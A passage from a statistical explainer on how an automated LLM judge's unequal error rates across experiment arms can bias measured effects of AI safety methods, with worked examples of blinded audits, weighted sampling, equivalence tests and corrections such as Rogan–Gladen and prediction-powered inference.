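Suppose 300 of 1,000 treatment answers are harmful, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both arms. It flags 270 harmful answers and 35 harmless ones. Auditors who know which arm each answer came from and believe in the method label 60 of the harmful answers harmless, including 54 that the judge had flagged. They count those 54 as false alarms, so the judge's specificity under treatment appears to be 88% instead of 95%. They also estimate the harmful rate at 24% instead of 30%. If the baseline rate is 40% and they label that arm correctly, they find an effect of −16 points when the true effect is −10.

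Hiding the arm from auditors takes the same steps as hiding it from the judge, including shuffling the answers. Auditors also shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which could sway them towards agreement. Even then, researchers who label their own experiment, as in the audit by Chang and colleagues, may work out the arm by recognising the typical refusals of a defence they designed. Cochrane treats both interests and expectations as sources of bias, so the best auditors are people who have no stake in the method and don't know what it is supposed to do.

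Adding auditors is no substitute for blinding them. Kahan and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of three assessors cuts a 10% false positive rate to 2.8% if their mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 10% if they all make the same mistakes. Three auditors who know which arm they are judging and expect the method to work are likely to share some mistakes.

Blinded auditors can also make the estimate worse if they review only the answers the judge flagged. Kahan and colleagues found that sending only suspected events for a second assessment typically increases bias, because nobody recovers the events the first assessor missed. In the earlier example, true harm falls from 40% to 30% and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%. The judge alone gives an effect of −13 points. Perfect auditors who removed every false alarm would leave rates of 36% and 22.5%, an effect of −13.5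 points, slightly further from the true −10.

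## How can you test whether error rates differ between arms?

To test for differential error, researchers hand-label a random sample of outputs from each arm and compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity between the arms. Most mistakes in these audits come from how researchers choose the sample and from how few truly harmful outputs it contains.

### Equal agreement proves little

A judge can agree with human labels equally often in both arms, and the estimated effect can still be badly wrong. Suppose the true effect is −10 points and the judge behaves as follows.

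| | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 40% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 76.7% |
| Specificity | 95% | 100% |
| Agreement with the truth | 93% | 93% |
| Flagged by the judge | 39% | 23% |

The observed effect is −16 points. The judge makes seven mistakes per hundred outputs in each arm. In the baseline arm, four are misses and three are false alarms, while in the treatment arm all seven are misses. Agreement is the same in both arms because it doesn't distinguish misses, which lower the flagged rate, from false alarms, which raise it.

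Two tests can have the same overall agreement with a comparison method but make different kinds of errors. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes two hypothetical tests that each agree with a comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people. The first test is positive for 40 of the 59 people who are positive by the comparison method (68%), and the second for 40 of 41 (98%). The guidance therefore discourages companies from reporting overall agreement or kappa alone.

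### Drawing the audit sample

The audit should use outputs from the experiment itself, because a judge's error rates on a published benchmark may not carry over to them. *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013) recommends checking a random subsample of one's own study for this reason.

The simplest design is a random sample from each arm. If harm is rare, though, the annotators will spend most of their time on plain refusals. Sampling separately from the outputs that the judge flagged and the outputs that it passed usually makes better use of their time:

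1. Run one fixed version of the judge on every output in both arms.
2. Sort the outputs into four groups by arm and verdict, and record the size of each group.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Shuffle the sampled outputs, hide the arm and the verdict, and have annotators label them all by the same rules.
5. Weight each label by the size of its group divided by the number of outputs sampled from it.
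6. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each arm from the weighted counts, with intervals.

For example, suppose each arm has 1,000 outputs, and 400 are truly harmful in the baseline arm and 300 in the treatment arm. The judge's sensitivity is 90% in the baseline arm and 75% in the treatment arm, and its specificity is 95% in both. The annotators label 100 outputs from each group, and a typical sample looks like this.

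| Group | Outputs | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, flagged | 390 | 92 | 8 | 3.9 |
| Baseline, passed | 610 | 7 | 93 | 6.1 |
| Treatment, flagged | 260 | 87 | 13 | 2.6 |
| Treatment, passed | 740 | 10 | 90 | 7.4 |

In the baseline arm, the 92 harmful outputs that the judge flagged represent 92 × 3.9 = 358.8 outputs, and the 7 it missed represent 7 × 6.1 = 42.7. The estimated sensitivity is 358.8 / (358.8 + 42.7), or 89%. The same calculation gives 75% in the treatment arm. The estimated specificity is 95% in both arms.

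The 95% intervals for sensitivity are wide, about 80% to 95% in the baseline arm and 62% to 85% in the treatment arm. The baseline estimate depends heavily on those seven missed outputs, and would have been 85% if the sample had happened to contain ten.

For a simple random sample, the FDA recommends score or exact intervals, which are more reliable than the usual formula when a rate is near 100%. If a judge catches 20 of 20 harmful outputs, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, while the exact interval runs from 83% to 100%. For weighted counts, researchers can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* resamples whole questions when two models have answered the same ones. Safety experiments usually send the same prompts to both arms, so researchers should resample whole prompts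 too.

Annotators will sometimes be unable to decide how to label an output. Dropping those outputs removes the hardest cases and probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is. When a test gives unclear results, the FDA suggests doing the calculation twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. Auditors can do the same with unclear labels.

All four groups also need the same standard of labelling. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had an angiogram, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of disease. Using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a scan look too accurate on both measures. A judge could look too accurate for the same reason if chemists checked the outputs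 it flagged and crowdworkers checked the rest.

### Verification bias

Weighting matters because the annotators check a larger share of some groups than others. Doctors have the same problem when they confirm a diagnosis only in some patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors typically recommend a biopsy only if a blood test result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. Begg and Greenes (1983) warned in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification is Subject to Selection Bias* that leaving out the unverified cases can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy.

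The next table shows what happens if the researchers in the example above simply add up their 400 labels without weights.

| | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Unweighted estimate | 93% | 90% |
| True specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Unweighted estimate | 92% | 87% |

The unweighted figures show a sensitivity gap of about 3 points instead of 15, and a specificity gap where there is none. Researchers who put these figures into the bias formula would conclude that differential error made the method look about 2 points less safe, when it actually made it look 4.5 points safer.

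Labelling only the flagged outputs is worse, because you can then estimate only precision. The labelled sample would contain none of the harmful outputs the judge missed, so sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Comparing precision between the arms doesn't help much, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

Begg and Greenes's correction takes the disease rate among verified patients who tested positive and applies it to unverified patients who tested positive. It does the same for patients who tested negative. The weights in step 5 have the same effect. This approach works if only the test result determines who gets verified. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction's inputs become biased if doctors also use other information about the patient to decide whom to verify.

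An auditor who picks out passed outputs that look suspicious causes this problem. If the 100 baseline outputs from the passed group contained 13 harmful ones instead of 7, the weighted sensitivity would be 82%. The researchers couldn't correct this estimate because they wouldn't know each output's chance of selection. They can group outputs by judge score, answer length or prompt topic, provided they record these for every output and sample at random within each group. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* applies the same principle to medical records.

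The missing weights could matter a great deal in *AI Security Leaderboard*. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the paper sampled 400 outputs, balanced between those its automated system had flagged and those it had passed, and calculated error rates from the raw counts. By this calculation, the system missed 24.7% of Gemini's jailbreaks and 23.0% of Grok's, and the paper concluded that the system's errors did not affect comparisons between models.

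In the sample, 20% of the outputs the system passed for Gemini and 36% of those it passed for Grok were really jailbreaks. The miss rates these figures imply depend on how many outputs the system flagged in the full experiment. If it flagged 10% of Gemini's outputs and 30% of Grok's, for example, it missed about 66% of Gemini's jailbreaks and 46% of Grok's. The 10% and 30% are only illustrative, but the published miss rates could easily be nearly equal just because of the sampling.

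### Testing for a difference

The most direct test is to subtract one arm's sensitivity from the other's and do the same for specificity. In the example, sensitivity is 14 points lower under treatment, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 27 points. Specificity differs by less than half a point, with an interval from about −4 to +5. Four hundred labels are therefore barely enough to detect a 15-point drop in sensitivity, and the estimate of its size is imprecise.

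When a simple random sample contains few harmful outputs, an exact test is safer than one that relies on a normal approximation. Fisher's exact test uses only the truly harmful outputs and calculates how often chance alone would divide the misses between the arms at least as unevenly as observed. If the judge catches 18 of 20 harmful outputs on the baseline and 13 of 20 under treatment, the two-sided p-value is 0.13, even though the catch rates differ by 25 percentage points. The test doesn't suit weighted counts because it needs the actual number of outputs.

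A regression can test both error rates at once. It models the judge's verdict from the true label and the arm:

log-odds of a harmful verdict = a + b × truth + c × arm + d × truth × arm

Here truth is 1 for harmful outputs and arm is 1 for the treatment. Moving from baseline to treatment changes the log-odds by c among harmless outputs and by c + d among harmful ones. Specificity is therefore equal in the two arms only if c is zero, and sensitivity only if c + d is zero. Both hold only when c and d are both zero, so the test should cover them together.

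It is easy to make the mistake of testing only the interaction, d. Suppose the judge is more lenient under treatment, so that the odds of a harmful verdict fall to a third for both harmful and harmless outputs. Sensitivity drops from 90% to 75% and specificity rises from 95% to 98.3%. Both changes make the treatment look safer, but d is zero because the odds fell by the same factor for both kinds of output.

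Regression also lets researchers adjust for other variables. Lyles, Tang and colleagues (2011), in *Validation Data-Based Adjustments for Outcome Misclassification in Logistic Regression*, used validation data from a study of HIV to show that error rates can depend on patient characteristics. In a safety experiment, the relevant variables might be the topic of the prompt or how obvious the harm is. If the gap in error rates between the arms disappears after this adjustment, those variables probably explain it. The estimated treatment effect is still biased, because the two arms contain different mixes of outputs.

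Tang and colleagues suggest fitting models with and without differential error and choosing between them by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In the regression above, AIC selects the model with differential error when the joint test of c and d has a p-value below about 0.135. This threshold is more lenient than the usual 0.05, but a small audit can still lead to choosing the simpler model merely because there is too little data to support the other one.

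Another test estimates the bias in the effect directly. Each labelled output gets a score of +1 if the judge raised a false alarm, −1 if it missed harm and 0 if it was right. The weighted average score for an arm is its flagged rate minus its true harm rate, so the difference between the two arms' averages equals the observed effect minus the true effect.

In the example, the average error is −1.2 points on the baseline and −4.0 under treatment. The estimated bias is −2.9 points, close to the true value of −3, with a 95% interval from −8.8 to +3.1. This interval includes zero, although the interval for the gap in sensitivity does not. The two tests measure different things, since the bias here combines −4.5 points from differential error, partly offset by +1.5 from the ordinary shrinkage that an imperfect judge causes. Equal average errors would mean that the estimated effect is right, but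 they wouldn't show that the judge's error rates are equal.

### What Youden's J misses

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proposes comparing J between the two models. It reports this comparison for exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where "positive" means correct. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J on biology questions was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen, a difference of −0.35 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.19). On mathematics questions, the values were 0.64 and 0.67, a difference of −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08). The judge was therefore much less informative about Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's in biology, with no clear difference in mathematics.

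A large difference in J between arms is good evidence of differential error, but equal J is only weak evidence against it, because changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out. Suppose sensitivity falls from 90% at baseline to 80% under treatment, while specificity rises from 85% to 95%. J is 0.75 in both arms. If true harm falls from 40% to 30%, the judge flags 45% of baseline outputs and 27.5% of treatment outputs, so the observed effect is −17.5 points. It would have been −7.5 points if the treatment arm had the baseline error rates. The changes in sensitivity and specificity shift the effect by 10 points however common harm is.

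A judge that is more lenient or more severe towards one arm can bias the effect heavily while barely changing J. The paper treats an interval for the difference in J that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for assuming equal calibration. But its simulations set sensitivity equal to specificity for each model, so a rise in one could not offset a fall in the other.

### How many labels does the audit need?

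The number of truly harmful outputs limits how well an audit can compare sensitivity. For a simple random sample, the number needed in each arm for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(s₀(1 − s₀) + s₁(1 − s₁))]² / (s₀ − s₁)²

where s₀ and s₁ are the two sensitivities and m is their average. Dividing n by the share of harmful outputs gives the number that annotators have to label.

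| Sensitivities to tell apart | Harmful outputs per arm | Labels in an arm with 30% harm | With 5% harm | With 2% harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | 100 | 334 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 686 | 2,287 | 13,720 | 34,300 |

A safety method that works makes harmful outputs scarce, so the better the method, the more labels the audit needs from the treatment arm.

Sampling by verdict can still give a poor estimate of the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the treatment arm has 10,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 670 outputs, including 180 harmful ones, and passes 9,330, including the other 20. Annotators could label all 670 flagged outputs fairly quickly. But if they also labelled a random 300 of the passed outputs, there is a more than 50% chance that they would find none of the 20 missed harmful outputs and so estimate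 the sensitivity at 100%.

Finding no harmful outputs in 300 is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 93 missed outputs and a sensitivity of only 66%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* simulated this situation and found the correction methods inadequate for studies with few false negatives.

A second judge can help find harmful outputs that the first judge missed. The FDA accepts a design that applies the reference standard to every case where two tests disagree and to a random sample of the cases where they agree. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes's method to two or three tests, with a separate calculation for each combination of results. If the second judge caught 15 of the 20 missed outputs, the estimate would improve considerably. The worst case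 would hardly change, because even if 300 of the outputs that both judges passed were checked and found clean, that group could still contain about 90 harmful ones.

When harm is this rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Specificity is measured on harmless outputs, which are plentiful, but detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 94% takes about 8,160 of them in each arm.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues offer a way to divide labels between harmful and harmless outputs to estimate the harm rate precisely. They start with a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each true label, and use its error rates to allocate the rest. If 2% of outputs are harmful, their variance formula implies about 36 harmless outputs for every harmful one with the judge above. An audit designed only to compare sensitivities would use a very different split.

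### A non-significant difference isn't equality

With 20 harmful outputs in each arm, a test would detect a drop in the judge's sensitivity from 90% in one arm to 75% in the other only about a quarter of the time. A non-significant result would therefore be very weak evidence that sensitivity is the same in both arms.

Even a careful audit can fail to establish whether error rates differ between arms, as happened in one medical trial. In *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023) used a language model to search the notes of 2,512 hospital patients for conversations about the goals of their care. Doctors in the treatment arm had received an emailed guide that encouraged these conversations. Four people spent 204 hours reading the full records of 159 randomly selected patients, without knowing which arm each patient was in.

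The team reported the model's accuracy for both arms together and assumed equal error in each when calculating the trial's power. It argued that uneven accuracy across kinds of patient is less likely to bias a randomised trial, because randomisation balances the patients. But randomisation doesn't balance what doctors write afterwards, and doctors could have used the guide's suggested wording in their notes. Only 54 of the 159 patients had a recorded conversation. If these were split evenly between the arms, an audit of them would have about a 30% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% in one arm to 75% in the other.

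Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim that the two arms have equal error rates. They choose a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless, and conclude that the rates are close enough only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. They usually use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

The margin should depend on the claim the experiment is meant to support. In the running example, the observed effect is −13 points, with a 95% interval from −17.1 to −8.9 before any allowance for judge error. If the paper claims only that the method reduces harm, judge error could exaggerate the benefit by up to 8.9 points without undermining that claim. The 90% interval for the bias is −7.9 to +2.1, which allows an exaggeration of at most 7.9 points, so the claim still holds.

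If the paper claims a reduction of at least 5 points, the margin is only 3.9 points and the audit fails. More labels would probably not change this result, because the true bias of −3 points is so close to the margin. The researchers would do better to use the audit to correct the estimate.

Researchers can also set separate margins for sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 5% of treatment outputs are harmful and the claim would still hold with 2 points of differential error. A 20-point gap in sensitivity and a 1-point gap in specificity would each add about 1 point of error. If the judge's true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 95% in both arms, showing that the sensitivity gap is within 20 points takes about 40 harmful outputs per arm, while showing that the specificity gap is within about 1 point takes about 8,100 harmless outputs per arm. A 5-point margin for both rates would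 be needlessly strict for sensitivity and far too loose for specificity.

The researchers should fix the margin before they see the labels, since they could otherwise choose one that the interval happens to fit.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Annotators' mistakes can make the judge's error rates appear to differ between arms even if the mistakes are equally common in both. Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both arms, and annotators mislabel 5% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, independently of the judge.

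| | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 40% | 5% |
| Labelled harmful by annotators | 41% | 9.5% |
| Judge's true sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's apparent sensitivity | 84% | 48% |

Half of the treatment outputs that the annotators labelled harmful are actually harmless. The judge correctly passes nearly all of these, but the audit counts each pass as a miss. A second blind check of every output that the annotators labelled harmful, whatever the judge's verdict, would remove most of this error.

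Many teams instead recheck only the outputs where the annotators and the judge disagree. This can only make the judge look better, because a recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but cases where both made the same mistake are never reviewed. The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against it, noting that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement.

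In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an imperfect comparison method agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211. Rechecking the 9 disagreements raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The test's sensitivity calculated from the revised results is 98%, but its real sensitivity is 86%.

*AI Security Leaderboard* rechecked the 84 of 600 outputs on which its automated system and the first human labels disagreed. Reviewers relabelled them without seeing the earlier label or the system's verdict, and changed 18.

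| | First labels | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Jailbreaks missed, overall | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Jailbreaks missed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed, Grok 4.3 | 24.5% | 23.0% |

The gap between the two models shrank from 7.0 points to 1.7. Some of the 18 changes were surely right, and the blinding was good practice. But replacing the reviewers with coin flips would have cut the overall miss rate even further, to about 16%, so the improvement alone is not evidence that the new labels are better.

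Nobody rechecked the other 516 outputs in the same way. Two annotators had independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their kappa of 0.80 implies that they disagreed on roughly one output in ten. At that rate, a second reading of all 600 outputs would change about 60 labels, and the recheck changed only 18. If the other 40 or so were among the 516, changing them would lower the agreement to about 82%, which is less than it was before the recheck.

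Researchers can correct this by sending a random sample of the agreements through the same blind recheck and weighting each result by the number of agreements it represents. According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some agreements against a true reference standard. When comparing arms, researchers should sample each arm separately, because shared mistakes may be more common in one of them.

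## How can the estimated effect be corrected?

Researchers can use the human labels from an audit both to test the judge and to correct the estimated effect. They can subtract the judge's average error in each arm from that arm's flagged rate, or use the Rogan–Gladen formula to work back from each arm's flagged rate to its true rate. Both methods remove the bias from differential error if each arm has its own audit. If researchers apply one arm's error rates to both arms, the result can be further from the truth than the raw estimate.

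The examples below use the judge from the running example. Its sensitivity is 90% on the baseline and 75% under treatment, and its specificity is 95% in both arms. The true harm rate falls from 40% to 30%, but the judge flags 39% and 26%, so the observed effect is −13 points instead of −10.

### Subtracting the judge's error

This judge's harmful rate is 1 point too low on the baseline. In every hundred treatment outputs, it misses 7.5 harmful ones and wrongly flags 3.5 harmless ones, so its harmful rate there is 4 points too low.

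| | Baseline | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's harmful rate | 39% | 26% | −13 points |
| Judge's average error | −1 point | −4 points | −3 points |
| Corrected harmful rate | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

The corrected effect is the observed effect minus the difference in average error:

−13 − (−3) = −10

The audit in the previous section, which used 100 labels from each combination of arm and verdict, estimated the difference in average error at −2.9 points. Correcting for this difference gives an effect of −10.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to −3.

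This method doesn't assume that the judge is accurate or that its error rates are equal in the two arms. It requires a random audit sample from each arm, with known sampling probabilities. Auditing only the baseline would not correct the effect, because subtracting −1 from both arms leaves it at −13.

Education researchers use the same correction when the outcome of a randomised trial is a piece of writing. Mozer and Miratrix (2023), in *More power to you*, trained a model on essays that people had scored and used it to predict a score for every essay in the trial. For each arm, they took the average predicted score and added the average difference, human score minus predicted score, on the essays that people had scored. They proved that the resulting effect estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor. In simulated trials of 1,000 essays, with people scoring between 100 and 950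 of them, the corrected estimate consistently had more statistical power than an estimate from the human scores alone.

The correction recovers the effect that human annotators would have found by scoring everything, which isn't necessarily the true effect. If the annotators favour one arm, the corrected estimate will be biased towards that arm too.

Statisticians now call this general approach prediction-powered inference. It takes a precise but biased estimate from many automated predictions and uses a small labelled sample to remove the bias. Farahat traces the idea to work on two-phase sampling from 1934.

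Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, apply the correction to individual documents, in a method they call design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, an output that nobody audited keeps the judge's verdict as its score, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. An audited output gets

score = verdict + (human label − verdict) / probability of being audited

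In the audit above, people labelled 100 of the 390 flagged baseline outputs, so a false alarm among those 100 scores 1 − 3.9 = −2.9. They also labelled 100 of the 610 passed outputs, so a missed harmful output among those 100 scores 6.1. The scores average 40.2% on the baseline and 30.0% under treatment, which again gives an effect of −10.1 points, although they make no sense as verdicts on single outputs. Researchers can also use the scores in a regression, for example to see whether the effect depends on the prompt's topic.

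The method stays valid under differential error because the researchers set the audit probabilities themselves. Egami and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets. In one, a language model labelled 500 texts as misinformation or not, with 78% accuracy. The share it labelled as misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval around that share contained the true share in 0.6% of repeated samples. With 100 human labels, the correction removed the bias and raised the interval's coverage to 96%.

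The corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few audited errors. In the running example, each missed harmful output that the auditors find in the treatment arm represents 7.4 outputs, so finding one more would raise that arm's estimated harmful rate by 0.74 points. Farahat makes a similar point about the model that labelled job postings as remote. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of the remote jobs the model missed, and the precision of the corrected pay gap would depend on those 18.

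### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The other correction uses sensitivity and specificity. An arm's flagged rate equals (1 − Sp) + J × its true rate, and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With each arm's own error rates, it recovers both true rates:

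- Baseline: (0.39 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.85 = 40%
- Treatment: (0.26 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%

The effect is −10 points, as with subtraction.

Lee and colleagues recommend this formula for language-model judges and provide a confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the judged outputs and the human labels. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged outputs, 200 human labels, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate they tried. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's misses and false alarms cancelled out.

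When harm is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can make the formula's corrected rate badly wrong. Suppose 2% of treatment outputs are harmful and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 6.7% of outputs. If the audit overestimates specificity by two points, at 97%, the corrected rate is 4.3%. If it underestimates specificity by two points, at 93%, the corrected rate is −0.4%, which is impossible.

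### Using one set of error rates for both arms

Reusing the judge's baseline error rates to correct the treatment arm can make the estimate worse, though it avoids a second audit, which would double the cost of labelling. In the running example, this correction gives a treatment rate of 0.21 / 0.85 = 24.7% and an effect of −15.3 points. That is 5.3 points from the true effect, whereas the raw estimate was off by 3 points.

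Pooling the two audits is no better. Combining equal random samples from the two arms gives a sensitivity of about 84% and an estimated effect of −16.5 points. The next table compares these choices with the case where the judge keeps its baseline error rates under treatment.

| Method | Effect if error rates are equal | Effect if sensitivity falls to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −8.5 | −13.0 |
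| Subtraction, with an audit of each arm | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each arm's own rates | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, baseline rates for both arms | −10.0 | −15.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled rates for both arms | −10.0 | −16.5 |

If both arms share the same error rates, subtracting one arm from the other cancels the specificity terms, and the corrected effect is the observed effect divided by J. For an imperfect judge that beats chance, J is between 0 and 1, so dividing by it always makes the effect larger and never changes its sign. As Schultzberg notes, this corrects the shrinkage that equal error causes. But if differential error has already exaggerated or reversed the effect, dividing by J moves the estimate further from the true effect.

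Lee and colleagues state that using a judge's error rates from an audited set to correct another set requires the judge to be equally likely to give each verdict in both sets for outputs with the same true label. The share of harmful outputs can differ between the sets. In one of their simulations, the true rate was 50% in the corrected set and varied from 25% to 75% in the audited set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the subtraction estimate did not, because a judge's average error depends on how common harm is even when its sensitivity and specificity are fixed.

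This is an advantage when the human labels come from an earlier experiment. When applied to two arms, though, the assumption is the same as assuming non-differential error. Lee and colleagues defend it by arguing that researchers usually keep the same judge and prompt for both sets. This defence is weak in a safety experiment because the treatment can change the answers the judge reads.

They suggest a partial remedy: measure the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correct each group, and then average. Researchers could then use the same error rates for both arms if the judge treats answers of similar length alike in both. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, go further by fitting a statistical model that predicts the gap between human and automated ratings from features such as length and sentiment. Both approaches require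 researchers to have measured the features that affect the judge's errors, whereas subtraction with an audit of each arm doesn't.

### When shared error rates pointed the wrong way

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler tested these corrections on the Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B exam answers from the previous section, using an answer key as the ground truth. The study compared the accuracy of models from different developers, so it wasn't a safety experiment. The judges saw each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer.

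Fiedler used labels from a random third of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates only on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as if Qwen were an established model with existing labels and Gemma a new model with none. A safety team that reused an old baseline audit would be doing much the same.

The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last two rows use PPI++, a version of the subtraction method that gives less weight to poor judges.

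| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
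| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind Qwen. The judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models meant dividing the raw difference by a J of 0.38, which widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval far from zero. Using Gemma's own error rates avoided this false confidence, but Gemma's J was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number produced an interval more than 100 points wide.

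PPI++ recovered the correct sign but overshot the true difference by about 10 points with the first judge and about 9 with the second, Gemma 4 31B. The method is unbiased over repeated random splits of the questions, but all these estimates came from a single split, so an unusual split is the most likely cause, though three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology still missed the true difference.

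The mathematics result may be more relevant to safety experiments with small effects. The two models were almost equally accurate, but Qwen was clearly ahead in the raw verdicts, and using Qwen's error rates to correct both models nearly doubled this false gap. Both PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth.

In mathematics, comparing J gave no clear warning for either judge. Comparing sensitivity would have given a clearer warning with Mistral Large, whose sensitivity was 6.0 points lower for Gemma (95% interval 2.1 to 9.9).

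Fiedler repeated the tests on law and engineering questions, for a total of eight comparisons across four subjects and two judges. The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts in all eight. PPI++, with the same number of labels, was closer than the raw verdicts in six. In the other two, the raw verdicts were almost exactly right because the judge misjudged both models' accuracy by similar amounts.

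The arms of a safety experiment often share an underlying model, so the judge's error rates may differ less between them than between Gemma and Qwen. But a team can't know that without auditing both arms, and after the audit it no longer needs to use the same error rates for both.

### How precise are the corrections?

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the subtraction estimate for one arm. Write f for the flagged rate, p for the true rate, e for the share of outputs that the judge mislabels, n for the number of judged outputs and m for the number of separate audited ones. Then

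variance = f(1 − f) / n + [e − (f − p)²] / m

The first term comes from the limited number of judged outputs, and the second from the limited number of human labels. Suppose each arm of the running example has 1,000 judged outputs and another 200 that people have also labelled.

| | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate (f) | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| True rate (p) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share mislabelled (e) | 0.07 | 0.11 |
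| Variance from the judged outputs | 0.00024 | 0.00019 |
| Variance from the audit | 0.00035 | 0.00054 |

The four variances add up to 0.00132, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±7.1 points, so the corrected effect is −10 points with a 95% interval from −17.1 to −2.9. In practice, researchers would replace the true rates with estimates from the audit. If both arms answered the same prompts, resampling whole prompts would usually narrow the interval.

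Most of the uncertainty comes from the audit. Even with unlimited judged outputs, the margin would still be ±5.9 points. Labelling 400 outputs per arm in the audit instead of 200 would narrow the margin slightly more than that, to ±5.8.

Chen and colleagues prove that, when the audit is a random sample of the outputs under study, subtraction is more precise in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen formula for any imperfect judge that beats chance. The formula divides by J, which magnifies the noise along with the signal. PPI++ is more precise still. It estimates an arm's harmful rate as

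harmful rate in the audit + λ × (flagged rate among judged outputs − flagged rate in the audit)

A weight λ of 1 gives ordinary subtraction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the labels. In the example, it is about 0.71 in the baseline arm and 0.64 in the treatment arm.

| Method | Margin for the effect |
|---|---|
| Raw verdicts (centred on −13) | ±4.1 points |
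| Human labels alone | ±9.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, each arm's own rates | ±8.9 points |
| Subtraction | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ with the best weights | ±6.4 points |

The estimate from the raw verdicts has the narrowest margin of error only because that margin leaves out the judge's bias. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate that is barely more precise than one made without the judge's verdicts.

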